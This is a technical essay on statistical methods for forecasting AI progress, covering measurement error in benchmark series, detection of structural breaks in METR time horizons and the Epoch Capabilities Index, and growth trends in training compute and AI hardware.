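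The Kalman filter can include these errors without any new parameters to estimate. Each score's measurement variance is the square of its standard error, and the filter adds this to the variance of its prediction before calculating the weights. Including the errors lowers the growth estimate for March 2026 from 6.1 points per half-year to 5.9, assuming GPT-5.4 Pro has the same standard error as Gemini 3 Pro and leaving the other settings unchanged. The change is small because the largest errors are in the oldest scores, which have little influence by then.

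METR's time horizons have the opposite problem. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, while Lee reports that the hardest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours. On the natural log scale, the interval is ln(66/5) = 2.58 wide. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.66, or almost one doubling. METR had the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.5, for which it first published an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a statement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR doubted that the upper end reflected the model's real capability and attributed it to the shortage of long tasks.

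A forecaster who treats all of METR's points as equally accurate will overreact to the newest ones. Suppose a forecaster extends Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon by ten weeks at a doubling time of 131 days. This predicts a horizon of 7.7 hours for February 2026, to which the forecaster assigns a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours. With a standard error of 0.66, the weight on this new value is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.43) = 0.27, and the forecaster's estimate rises to 8.7 hours. With a standard error of 0.2, the weight would be 0.80 and the estimate 11 hours.

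According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 cut the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The improvement did not last long, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the larger set as nearly saturated.

### Shared tasks and correlated errors

Measurement errors are correlated across models, although the discussion so far has treated them as independent. METR gives every model much the same tasks, so if tasks of a certain length happen to be unusually hard for AI, the measured horizons of all models at that level will be too low. The number of tasks involved can be small. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 were.

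When two scores have standard errors s₁ and s₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference between them is

s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂

The standard error of the gain from Claude 3 Opus to o1-mini is 4.4 points if the errors in the two scores are independent, but 2.5 if their correlation is 0.8. The first two values in the half-year data are both GPT-4's score, so their errors have a correlation of 1 and the gain of zero is exact, however uncertain the score is.

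*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* complains that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on METR's chart overlap substantially, even though the second model was obviously better. A reply to the post points out that much of the uncertainty comes from the shared tasks, so the difference between two models is known more precisely than either model's horizon. This is a good defence for models of similar ability, but a weaker one for a trend running from minutes to many hours, because the two ends of the trend depend on different tasks. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too high, the recent horizons are too high and the trend is too steep.

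METR has already made one correction of this kind, described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Fixing a mistake in the statistical model lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and earlier ones by less. A filter that assumes independent errors assigns a very low probability to such a joint shift, because independent errors tend to cancel out across AI models. With ten AI models, the variance of the average error is 10% of the variance for one model if the errors are independent, but 55% if the correlation between them is 0.5.

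One remedy is to add the common error to the filter as another unknown that carries over from one model to the next. Another is to resample the tasks or benchmarks, recalculate every score and refit the trend each time, which preserves the correlations. Resampling can't reveal a mistake that affects all the tasks, such as consistently overestimating how long they take humans.

### Treating "at least 16 hours" as data

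METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated list of results, gives the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". This value is censored, meaning that only a lower bound is known. Entering it as exactly 16 hours would bias the growth estimate downwards, and leaving it out would discard the information that the model did very well.

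The correct likelihood for an entry of "above 16 hours" is the forecast probability that the horizon exceeds 16 hours. If the forecast is 14 hours with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, that probability is 39%, and ruling out everything below 16 hours raises the central estimate to about 23 hours. If the forecast had been 30 hours, the same entry would raise it only to 33 hours, because a horizon above 16 hours was already likely.

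The updated distribution is cut off below 16 hours, so it is no longer normal and the ordinary Kalman filter doesn't apply exactly. A forecaster can approximate the distribution with a normal one of the same mean and variance, or simulate thousands of possible paths and discard those below 16 hours at that date. The second method is a simple particle filter. Kim and colleagues also use particle filters to track volatility. If the bound is itself uncertain, the forecaster can give the paths below it a small weight instead of discarding them.

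### What twenty points can show

A single squared shock is a very noisy estimate of the variance. The standard deviation of ln(ε²) is 2.2, so the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of nine. Twenty shocks with the same variance give a usable estimate, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.1 times the estimated variance, but a volatility path requires a separate variance for each date.

With twenty data points, a forecaster can reliably detect even a single change in volatility only if it is large. If the first ten shocks are compared with the last ten, the observed standard deviations must differ by a factor of at least 1.9 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. For an 80% chance of detecting a change, the true factor has to be about 2.5. If the six ECI gains are split into two groups of three, the observed factor has to be at least 3.9. These figures assume that the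 growth rate is known, so the real requirements are higher.

Economists developed these models with far more data. With 946 observations, Kim and colleagues estimated σ as 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.03. If precision falls with the square root of the sample size, twenty observations would give a standard deviation of about 0.2, larger than the estimate itself. Stock and Watson had 208 quarters of inflation data and still chose the parameter that controls how fast volatility changes instead of estimating it at each forecast date. A volatility path fitted to twenty AI data points would mostly reflect its prior.

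There are simpler ways to allow for uneven noise. The table applies three of them to the ECI gains, each with q = 1.

| Treatment of noise | Growth estimate, September 2024 | Growth estimate, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shock variance | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Known measurement variances added | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Heavy-tailed shocks | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| Shock variance of 25 in the year to March 2025 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

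Known measurement variances are the best starting point because they use outside information and add no parameters, but they can't account for progress that is itself erratic.

Heavy-tailed shocks are a reasonable addition. They follow a Student t distribution, in which large surprises are more common than in a normal one. In an approximate version of the filter, this multiplies the shock variance by (ν + d²)/(ν + 1), where d is the surprise in standard deviations and ν sets how heavy the tails are. With ν = 4, the shock variance for the September 2024 gain is 1.7 times the usual one. The forecaster has to choose only ν, and one badly measured model can no longer move the trend very far. However, the trend also responds more slowly when growth really does change, as the estimate of 3.5 in September 2024 illustrates.

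A model with a single change in variance responds even more slowly, and the forecaster must also supply the date of the change. This model is easiest to defend when something outside the series justifies the date, such as a new set of tasks. A heavy-tailed model treats two large surprises in a row as independent, so the second adds to the evidence for faster growth, whereas a model with a change in variance treats both as part of the same volatile period and gives them less weight. Discounting the second surprise is riskier for AI, because a new training method can improve several releases in succession and then keep producing gains.

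## Sudden breaks: finding them in benchmark series and allowing for them in forecasts

With the settings used for the ECI, the local linear trend takes about two years to reflect most of a sudden change in growth. In a breakpoint model, growth is constant except at a few dates, when it jumps to a new value. A forecast from this model can use the new rate immediately, but only if the forecaster can find the date of the break and tell a real break from a run of large gains.

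### Fitting a line with a bend

The simplest breakpoint model is a line with one bend:

y(t) = a + b·t + c·max(t − k, 0) + e

Growth is b before the breakpoint k and b + c after it. For any given k this is an ordinary regression, so the forecaster tries each candidate date in turn and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. On the half-year ECI data, the search gives:

| Bend at end of | Growth before, points a year | Growth after, points a year | Sum of squared residuals | Forecast for September 2026 |
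|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bend | 11.6 | 11.6 | 64.6 | 161.5 |
| September 2023 | −4.9 | 13.6 | 18.6 | 164.2 |
| March 2024 | 2.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 | 166.0 |
| September 2024 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 33.3 | 166.2 |
| March 2025 | 9.8 | 16.1 | 50.4 | 166.0 |
| September 2025 | 10.7 | 18.9 | 55.6 | 167.4 |

A bend in March 2024 fits best by a wide margin, but the date barely affects the forecasts. They all lie between 164 and 168 because every bent line has to pass close to the last few scores. For a forecast six months ahead, whether the line bends matters more than when it bends.

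A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit proves nothing by itself. The usual remedy is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for each extra parameter:

BIC = n·ln(SSR/n) + k·ln n

Here SSR is the sum of squared residuals, k now stands for the number of parameters, and the model with the lower BIC is preferred. The bend adds two parameters, a date and a second growth rate. BIC is 19.4 for the straight line and 7.7 for the line with a bend in March 2024. That is a large gap, but BIC is an approximation for long series, and this one has only seven observations. AICc, a similar criterion that corrects for small samples, favors the straight line, at 29.6 against 69.9 for the bent one. With so few data points, whether a forecaster finds a break depends on which criterion they use. The bent line's AICc is so high because the line has five unknowns,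 counting the noise variance, and the correction for estimating that many from seven observations adds 60 points.

Significance tests also need adjusting when a search picked the break date, because the best of several tries will often look impressive by luck. March 2024 was picked because the fit was best there. Its F statistic is 33, and the usual p-value of about 0.5% is too low because it assumes the date was fixed in advance. In Stock and Watson's simulations with constant growth, the largest F statistic over all dates exceeded 3.2 half the time, whereas an F statistic at one preselected date exceeds 3.2 only about 7% of the time. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) gives the right thresholds for long series. For a single changing coefficient, the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 to a little under 9.

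With only six half-yearly gains, a forecaster can do the correction by hand. The two smallest gains, 0 and 1.1, come first. If growth never changed and the gains arrived in random order, those two would be equally likely to fall in any of the 15 possible pairs of half-years. Two of those pairs, the first two half-years and the last two, produce a break at least as strong as the observed one. The p-value is therefore 2/15, or 13%. If the forecaster had named the break date beforehand, it would have been 7%.

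*Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) extended the search to several breaks. The method fits every possible segment once, then finds the combination of segments with the smallest total error. A series of 17 points has at most 153 segments, so a computer can do this almost instantly. To decide how many breaks to keep, the method tests one break against none, then two against one, and stops when another break improves the fit too little. The forecaster has to set a minimum segment length, often 15% of the sample, because a line always fits two points exactly. For 17 points the minimum is three, which is still weak evidence of a trend. Very few AI series are long enough to support more than one break.

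### How much old data to keep

Discarding all the data from before a break, as most people do, can make forecasts worse (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2007, *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*). Older data bias the estimate of current growth but also reduce its variance.

The trade-off is easy to work out for a random walk whose growth changed once. Suppose that there are m gains after the break and the forecaster adds r gains from before it. The growth rate changed by δ, and the shocks have variance σ². The average of all the gains has an expected squared error of

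(r·δ/(m + r))² + σ²/(m + r)

where the first term is the squared bias. Using only the gains after the break gives σ²/m. Comparing the two, the older gains help if

δ² < σ²(1/m + 1/r)

The right-hand side is the variance of the estimated change in growth, so old data are worth keeping when the true change is smaller than the standard error of its estimate.

The table shows the typical error in estimated growth for the ECI. It assumes shocks of 3 points, two gains from before March 2024, and that growth rose by 3.5 points per half-year, or 7 a year.

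| Gains since the break | Error using only those gains | Error with two older gains added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Half a year after the break, the older data still improve the forecast slightly, even though they come from a period when growth was half as fast. After a year, they make it worse. By March 2026, with four gains since the break, the forecaster should drop the older data if growth changed by more than 2.6 points per half-year. The observed change was 7.2 points.

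This supports fitting the line from March 2024, which grows 15.1 points a year and forecasts 165.9 for September 2026, close to the outcome of 167. But the calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the date and size of the break. In September 2024 there was only one large gain, and nobody could tell whether it was the start of a new trend or a one-off jump. A new trend implied a score of 146.3 for March 2025, and a one-off jump implied about 137. The actual score was 144.9, so the new-trend reading was right. But the line fitted from March 2024 then forecast 154.1 for September 2025, which was four points too high, while the line through all the data forecast 146.7, three points too low.

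Choosing the start date with hindsight also makes the March 2024 forecast look more accurate. Starting the line every six months from March 2023 to March 2025 gives five forecasts for September 2026, and the March 2024 forecast, 165.9, is the highest. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest averaging forecasts over several windows when the break date is uncertain. The average of the five is 164.0, so about two points of the apparent accuracy come from picking the best start. The published interval would not reflect this. For the March 2024 line it is 6.5 points either side, about half the width of the interval for the full series, because the formula treats the start date as given.

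### The breaks of 2024

Epoch AI found the best-documented break in AI data in its own index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It refitted the index with older models included, which gave 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set records. It then tried 5,000 candidate dates for a change in growth rate and chose 8 April 2024. Growth was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

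With 17 points, the two extra parameters lower BIC if they cut the sum of squared residuals by more than 28%. The bend cut it by about 40%, and BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts that drop into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which is moderate evidence for a break. A forecaster who started with odds of four to one against a break would end up 59% sure of one. BIC counts the break date as a single ordinary parameter. If it were counted as two to allow for the search over dates, the drop in BIC would shrink from 3.4 points to 0.6.

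Epoch AI also resampled the 17 record-setters 2,000 times, and the bent line won on BIC in about 80% of the samples. The resampling shows how loosely the data fix the details:

| | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before, points a year | 6 | 11 |
| Growth after, points a year | 13 | 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

The acceleration is fairly well established, but its size and date are less certain. The lower end of the range for the date is three days after the release of GPT-4, so in some of the samples the bend falls at the oldest strong model in the series.

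METR's time horizons started growing faster at about the same time. Epoch AI estimates that they grew 40% faster from October 2024, enough to shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. That date is no more certain. When an independent analyst repeatedly dropped a random fifth of METR's record-setting models and refitted the line, the median breakpoint was late April 2024, and the middle 90% of the results ran from the start of 2023 to May 2024, a range that excludes October.

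The early breakpoints are weaker evidence against reasoning models as the cause of the acceleration than they seem. Most of them fall months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and several non-reasoning models lie on the faster trend. But a bent line has to be continuous, so fitting one distorts the date if the level also jumped. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models rise 14 and 6 points a year, and the reasoning line starts 4.7 points higher on 12 September 2024. Extended backwards, the reasoning line loses that lead at 8 points a year and meets the other line seven months earlier, in February 2024. A continuous fit shifts the breakpoint towards that crossing, even if nothing happened in February. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a later comparison of several curves, favours the two separate lines on three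 of its four measures.

The two series also confirm each other less than they appear to, because they share many models and both rely on tasks that a computer can grade quickly. Reasoning models learn largely from such tasks, so both series would show a break even if AI companies had improved their models only on those tasks.

A sceptic can also question the scales. *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that comparing rates of progress requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of capability. Benchmark points are equal steps in score, but not necessarily in capability, which is what people care about. If a point on the ECI represented half as much capability after April 2024 as before, converting points to capability would remove most of the break without changing any model's rank. This objection matters greatly for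 claims about how fast AI is improving, but less for forecasts of the index itself.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty depends on human completion time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models' horizons passed through that easier range between GPT-4 and the autumn of 2024. A given improvement in ability should therefore have lengthened horizons more before October 2024 than after, yet they grew faster after. If Fithian's curve is right, correcting the time-horizon scale would probably make the 2024 break bigger.

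### Claude Mythos Preview: a jump or a faster trend?

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, called AECI. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. The line through Anthropic's eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose 13.6 points a year. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, a level the line would have reached about five months later.

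The question in the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* was whether that progress was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, answered that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

Nobody could have known at the time whether Mythos was a one-off jump or the result of faster growth. If it was a one-off jump, later models of its class should stay 5.8 points above the old trend line. If growth had instead sped up six months before Mythos, it would have needed to rise by 11.6 points a year, to about 25, to put Mythos 5.8 points above the line. The next model, half a year later, should then be 11.6 points above the line. The two forecasts therefore differ by 5.8 points for that model and by 23 points two years after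 Mythos. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the change from one model to the next has a standard error of 2.8, so separating the two explanations by two standard errors takes six months and a comparable new model.

The next release after Mythos Preview was Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model, which was only 1.0 point above the old trend line and within the usual error. A general acceleration at Anthropic should have raised it by 6 points or more. The result suggested that the jump was confined to the larger Mythos models, which was a sensible conclusion in the spring.

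### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By the autumn the evidence had shifted. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR estimates that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This slope ratio comes from fitting two joined lines to the scores and dividing the slope of the second by the slope of the first. At the central estimate, Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at its former rate in one year.

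METR's overall judgement of roughly a doubling, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible, is less precise than that interval. Few people had expected such a large speed-up. thezvi reports that METR's team did not anticipate a substantial acceleration, and that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Part of the result depends on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a ratio of 1.7. METR attributes its higher figure to these newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Unreleased models are useful because they show where the frontier is now, but adding them mostly at the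 recent end can by itself steepen a trend. If a trend rises 15 points a year, dating a model three months before its release places it almost 4 points higher relative to the trend than using its release date.

The ratio also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR suggests that the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores are too low, the true acceleration is smaller.

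dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also matches the data well. METR's evidence does rule out a jump with no change in growth. The chart's faster trend is 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15. A ratio of 1.63 would make the new rate about 25, so the two versions differ by about 8 points after two years. This disagreement is much smaller than the one in the spring, mostly because there are now six more months of models to compare.

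All of this is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Readers can examine the slope ratio, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgement about what caused the acceleration.

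The causes matter to a forecaster because future growth depends on them. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It guesses that the use of AI in Anthropic's research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. If AI is speeding up its own development, the growth rate could keep rising.

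A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page by a pseudonymous writer, offers a less dramatic account. The growth rate of OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, and because OpenAI then led the field, the whole frontier seemed to accelerate. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024 but a similar doubling in late 2025. The commenter suggests that this may be the same gain from training reasoning models at scale, reaching Anthropic a year later. If there had been two separate accelerations, the growth rate of the industry's frontier should have doubled twice, and it has not. On this view, growth should now continue at the new rate.

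By the same argument, a record series that combines several companies can show a break even when no company's growth rate has changed. Suppose the leader stands at 150 and gains 10 points a year, while a rival at 145 gains 15. The rival catches up after one year, and from then on the record rises by 15 points a year instead of 10. Fitting each company's models separately avoids this false break but leaves even fewer data points for each fit.

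The most serious objection is that benchmarks may exaggerate improvement in actual work. According to Infobae, METR concedes that AECI measures easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities of public models are also becoming harder to measure.

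Naam goes much further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI in real projects. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's chart. He attributes the difference to selection, because benchmark tasks must have a clear right answer and real work seldom has one.

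This is the best evidence that usefulness didn't accelerate along with benchmark scores, and it deserves a lot of weight in forecasts of economic effects. It doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, since Naam uses little or no Anthropic data. Four months is also a short period, and workplace data have a selection effect, because people give harder jobs to better models, which can hold down the success rate while the models improve. Until someone tests successive models on the same messy tasks, forecasters can apply the faster growth to benchmark scores with some confidence, but to real research only with considerable doubt.

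### Breaks that have not happened yet

A forecaster who accepts a break in 2024 and perhaps another in 2025, then extends the latest trend for four years, assumes there will be no more breaks in that time. Two economics papers do not make this assumption.

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, assign some probability to a new break in each future period. After a break, the model draws new parameters from a common distribution, which it estimates from the parameters of past regimes. The forecast averages over possible futures with and without breaks. The method forecast US Treasury bill rates better than a range of alternatives.

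Koop and Potter (2007), in *Estimation and Forecasting in Models with Multiple Breaks*, leave the number of breaks open and let each regime's parameters depend on those of the previous regime. Their model can approximate either a few large breaks or a small change in every period. For US output growth and inflation, they found more breaks than earlier work had, and their estimated model was close to a time-varying parameter model with stochastic volatility. So the difference between sudden breaks and gradual drift is partly one of degree. The sparse prior that gave ECI growth a 10% chance of changing in each half-year is a simple model of this kind.

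Suppose growth starts from its latest value and each half-year has a probability p of a break, with break sizes averaging zero and having a standard deviation of D. Future breaks then add variance to a forecast in the same way as gradual drift, with p·D² in place of the drift variance q. The table starts from the ECI in March 2026 and uses growth of 7.75 points per half-year, estimated from the last four gains, and shocks of 3 points. The central forecasts are 165.7, 188.9 and 219.9, and the table gives their standard deviations.

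| Chance of a break per half-year | Typical break, points a year | September 2026 | March 2028 | March 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.4 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| 5% | 7 | 3.4 | 9.5 | 18.5 |
| 10% | 7 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 21.6 |
| 20% | 7 | 3.7 | 12.1 | 26.8 |
| 10% | 14 | 4.0 | 14.8 | 34.9 |

Forecasters can ignore future breaks when looking six months ahead, but over four years, even a 10% chance of a break like the one in 2024 in each half-year makes the forecast's standard deviation almost 50% larger.

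The forecast has the same variance as under drift but a different shape. With a 10% chance of a break in each half-year, the probability of no break in two years is 66%, so growth will most likely stay exactly where it is. But a change of more than 14 points a year has a probability of about 2%, compared with less than 0.2% under the equivalent drift. This difference matters to a forecaster worried about extreme outcomes, but a table of standard deviations doesn't show it.

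AI data give only a rough estimate of p. Epoch AI's series contains one break in eight half-years. With a uniform prior, in which every value of p is equally likely, this gives an average p of 20% and a 90% interval from 4% to 43%. That interval includes every value of p in the table except the first row's, which assumes no breaks. D is no easier to estimate from a single break. The method of Pesaran and colleagues estimates both p and D from past breaks, but with so few in the AI data, a forecaster has to borrow the values from other technologies or choose them by judgement.

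The forecast also depends on whether growth tends to return to normal after a break. Pesaran and colleagues draw each new regime's growth rate from a distribution common to all regimes, so unusually fast growth will probably be followed by slower growth. If the average regime grows at 12 points a year, midway between the two rates Epoch AI found, a 10% chance of a break per half-year lowers the central forecast by 1.6 points for March 2028 and by 5 points for March 2030. In Koop and Potter's approach, if growth is equally likely to speed up or slow down at a break, the possibility of breaks leaves the central forecast unchanged.

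Some forecasters expect a specific break. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models, takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand faster than everything else. METR, by contrast, saw no evidence at Anthropic of a serious bottleneck in the following 12 months, although it has little confidence in that finding. A forecaster can include either view in the model by giving breaks a non-zero average size. If every break were a slowdown of 7 points a year, a 10% chance of one per half-year would lower the average forecast for March 2028 by 3.5 points and the one for March 2030 by almost 13.

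## Changing growth in training compute, hardware and prices

Some forecasters expect progress to slow because reinforcement learning has used up its share of the computing budget. This is a forecast about compute, so data on compute, chips and prices might show a change in growth before benchmark scores do. Growth in these series has changed at times, but some of the largest apparent changes come only from which models, chips or performance levels a series includes.

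### Training compute

In a 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues divided the history of training compute into three eras. Compute doubled about every 20 months until around 2010, then about every six months once deep learning took hold. A separate group of much larger models appeared in late 2015, and their compute doubled about every ten months.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with 333 notable models instead of 98. A model counts as notable if it is highly cited, sets a record on a recognised benchmark, has historical importance or is widely used. Training compute for the 333 models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6, and Epoch AI recommends summarising the growth as a factor of 4 to 5 a year. Using only models since February 2022 gives a factor of 4.4 a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. This interval corresponds to doubling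 times from 3 to 20 months, so two years of data could hardly show whether growth had changed.

Epoch AI compared constant growth with three alternatives: a change in growth rate, a change in both growth rate and level, and hyperbolic growth. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the series rises, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The table shows how much each alternative changes BIC, where a negative number favours the alternative, and how often it wins when Epoch AI resamples the models. "Frontier" means models in the top ten by compute when released, excluding the outliers AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

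| Alternative to constant growth | Notable: change in BIC | Notable: share of resamples won | Frontier: change in BIC | Frontier: share of resamples won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New growth rate | +6.2 | 42% | −20.9 | 100% |
| New growth rate and level | +9.5 | 46% | −19.2 | 100% |
| Hyperbolic growth | +2.7 | 24% | +39.1 | 0% |

For notable models, no alternative clearly beats constant growth. A chi-squared test on the same fits does favour a change in growth rate, with a p-value of about 1%, but the data hardly constrain the new rate. In some resamples the best breakpoint is as late as October 2023, with barely ten models after it, and the range for the new rate extends beyond 100,000-fold growth a year.

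Growth in the training compute of frontier models, by contrast, almost certainly slowed. The best breakpoint is January 2018. Compute has grown 4.2 times a year since then, compared with 5.3 times a year over the whole period. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that early deep learning experiments were small for the hardware available, so researchers could scale them up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

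The choice of which AI models to include affects the estimated growth rate at least as much as the choice of curve. On the same data, the 2022 paper's definition of large models gives growth of 3.7 times a year instead of 5.3. Adding back the two AlphaGo systems, which used most of their compute to simulate games, lowers estimated growth since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. Over four years, compute would grow about 310-fold at 4.2 times a year and about 120-fold at 3.3.

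Training compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017, when they used far less than the largest models of other kinds. They caught up around 2020, and growth in the ten largest language models then slowed to a factor of 5.0 a year. The earlier growth was faster because researchers had chosen to scale up language models, which were still catching up. A forecaster who assumed that rate would last would have overestimated later growth.

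These choices would have changed a forecast made from GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and training compute had been growing by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 a year for frontier models. Extrapolating these rates gives 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, respectively, for the largest model in March 2023. GPT-4, released that month, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies growth by a factor of 4.5 a year since GPT-3.

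### The missing end of the compute series

Companies have since stopped disclosing the information outsiders need to estimate training compute. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run. Having almost no recent data has little effect on estimates of a fixed trend, but it makes a drifting growth rate hard to estimate, because that estimate depends mostly on the newest data.

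Suppose a forecaster in July 2025 estimates that compute is growing 4.5 times a year. On the log scale, that is 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Growth then drifts by about 0.3 a year on the same scale, so after one year it could be 3.3 or 6 times a year. The table gives the 95% interval for compute in November 2028, as a factor above or below the central forecast. It ignores errors in the last estimate and shocks to the level of compute.

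| Compute data end in | Constant growth | Drifting growth |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| November 2026 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

If growth drifts, the 16 missing months more than triple the factor. Fitting the model only to the available estimates would hide this problem and bias the result, because the values are not missing at random. The companies that still publish enough detail mostly train smaller models. For example, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 used less than 1% as much compute as Grok 4. A series that gradually loses its largest models will show a slowdown even if growth has not slowed.

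Company spending can partly fill the gap. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of findings, Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. A Kalman filter can treat such figures as extra, noisier measurements of training compute. But they also include compute used to serve customers, so total compute could keep growing at the same rate while growth in training compute slowed.

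### Chips and data centres

Hardware data are more up to date, because chip makers publish their revenue and satellites can photograph construction sites. Epoch AI usually expresses capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Its growth estimates still vary widely with the measure and the period:

| Measure | Period | Growth, times a year |
|---|---|---|
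| Installed Nvidia computing power | since 2019 | 2.3 |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5 |
| New capacity sold each quarter | 2022–2025 | 3.3 |
| New capacity sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 |
| Largest single data centre | August 2024 to May 2026 | 3.3 |
| All AI chips sold to date, peak 8-bit speed | year to mid-2026 | 2.6 |
| All AI chips sold to date, capacity to run agents | year to mid-2026 | 4.6 |

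Epoch AI's figures are not good evidence that growth in AI computing capacity has accelerated. The record capacity for a single site has doubled about every seven months since xAI's Colossus 1 opened in August 2024, according to Epoch AI. That looks faster than the 2.5 times a year that its *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports for the leading systems in a data set of over 500 machines. But the single-site trend rests on only ten records, and when Epoch AI randomly varied their capacities and opening dates within the likely errors, 90% of the fitted rates were between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. The measures also differ, since one data centre may house several separate computing clusters.

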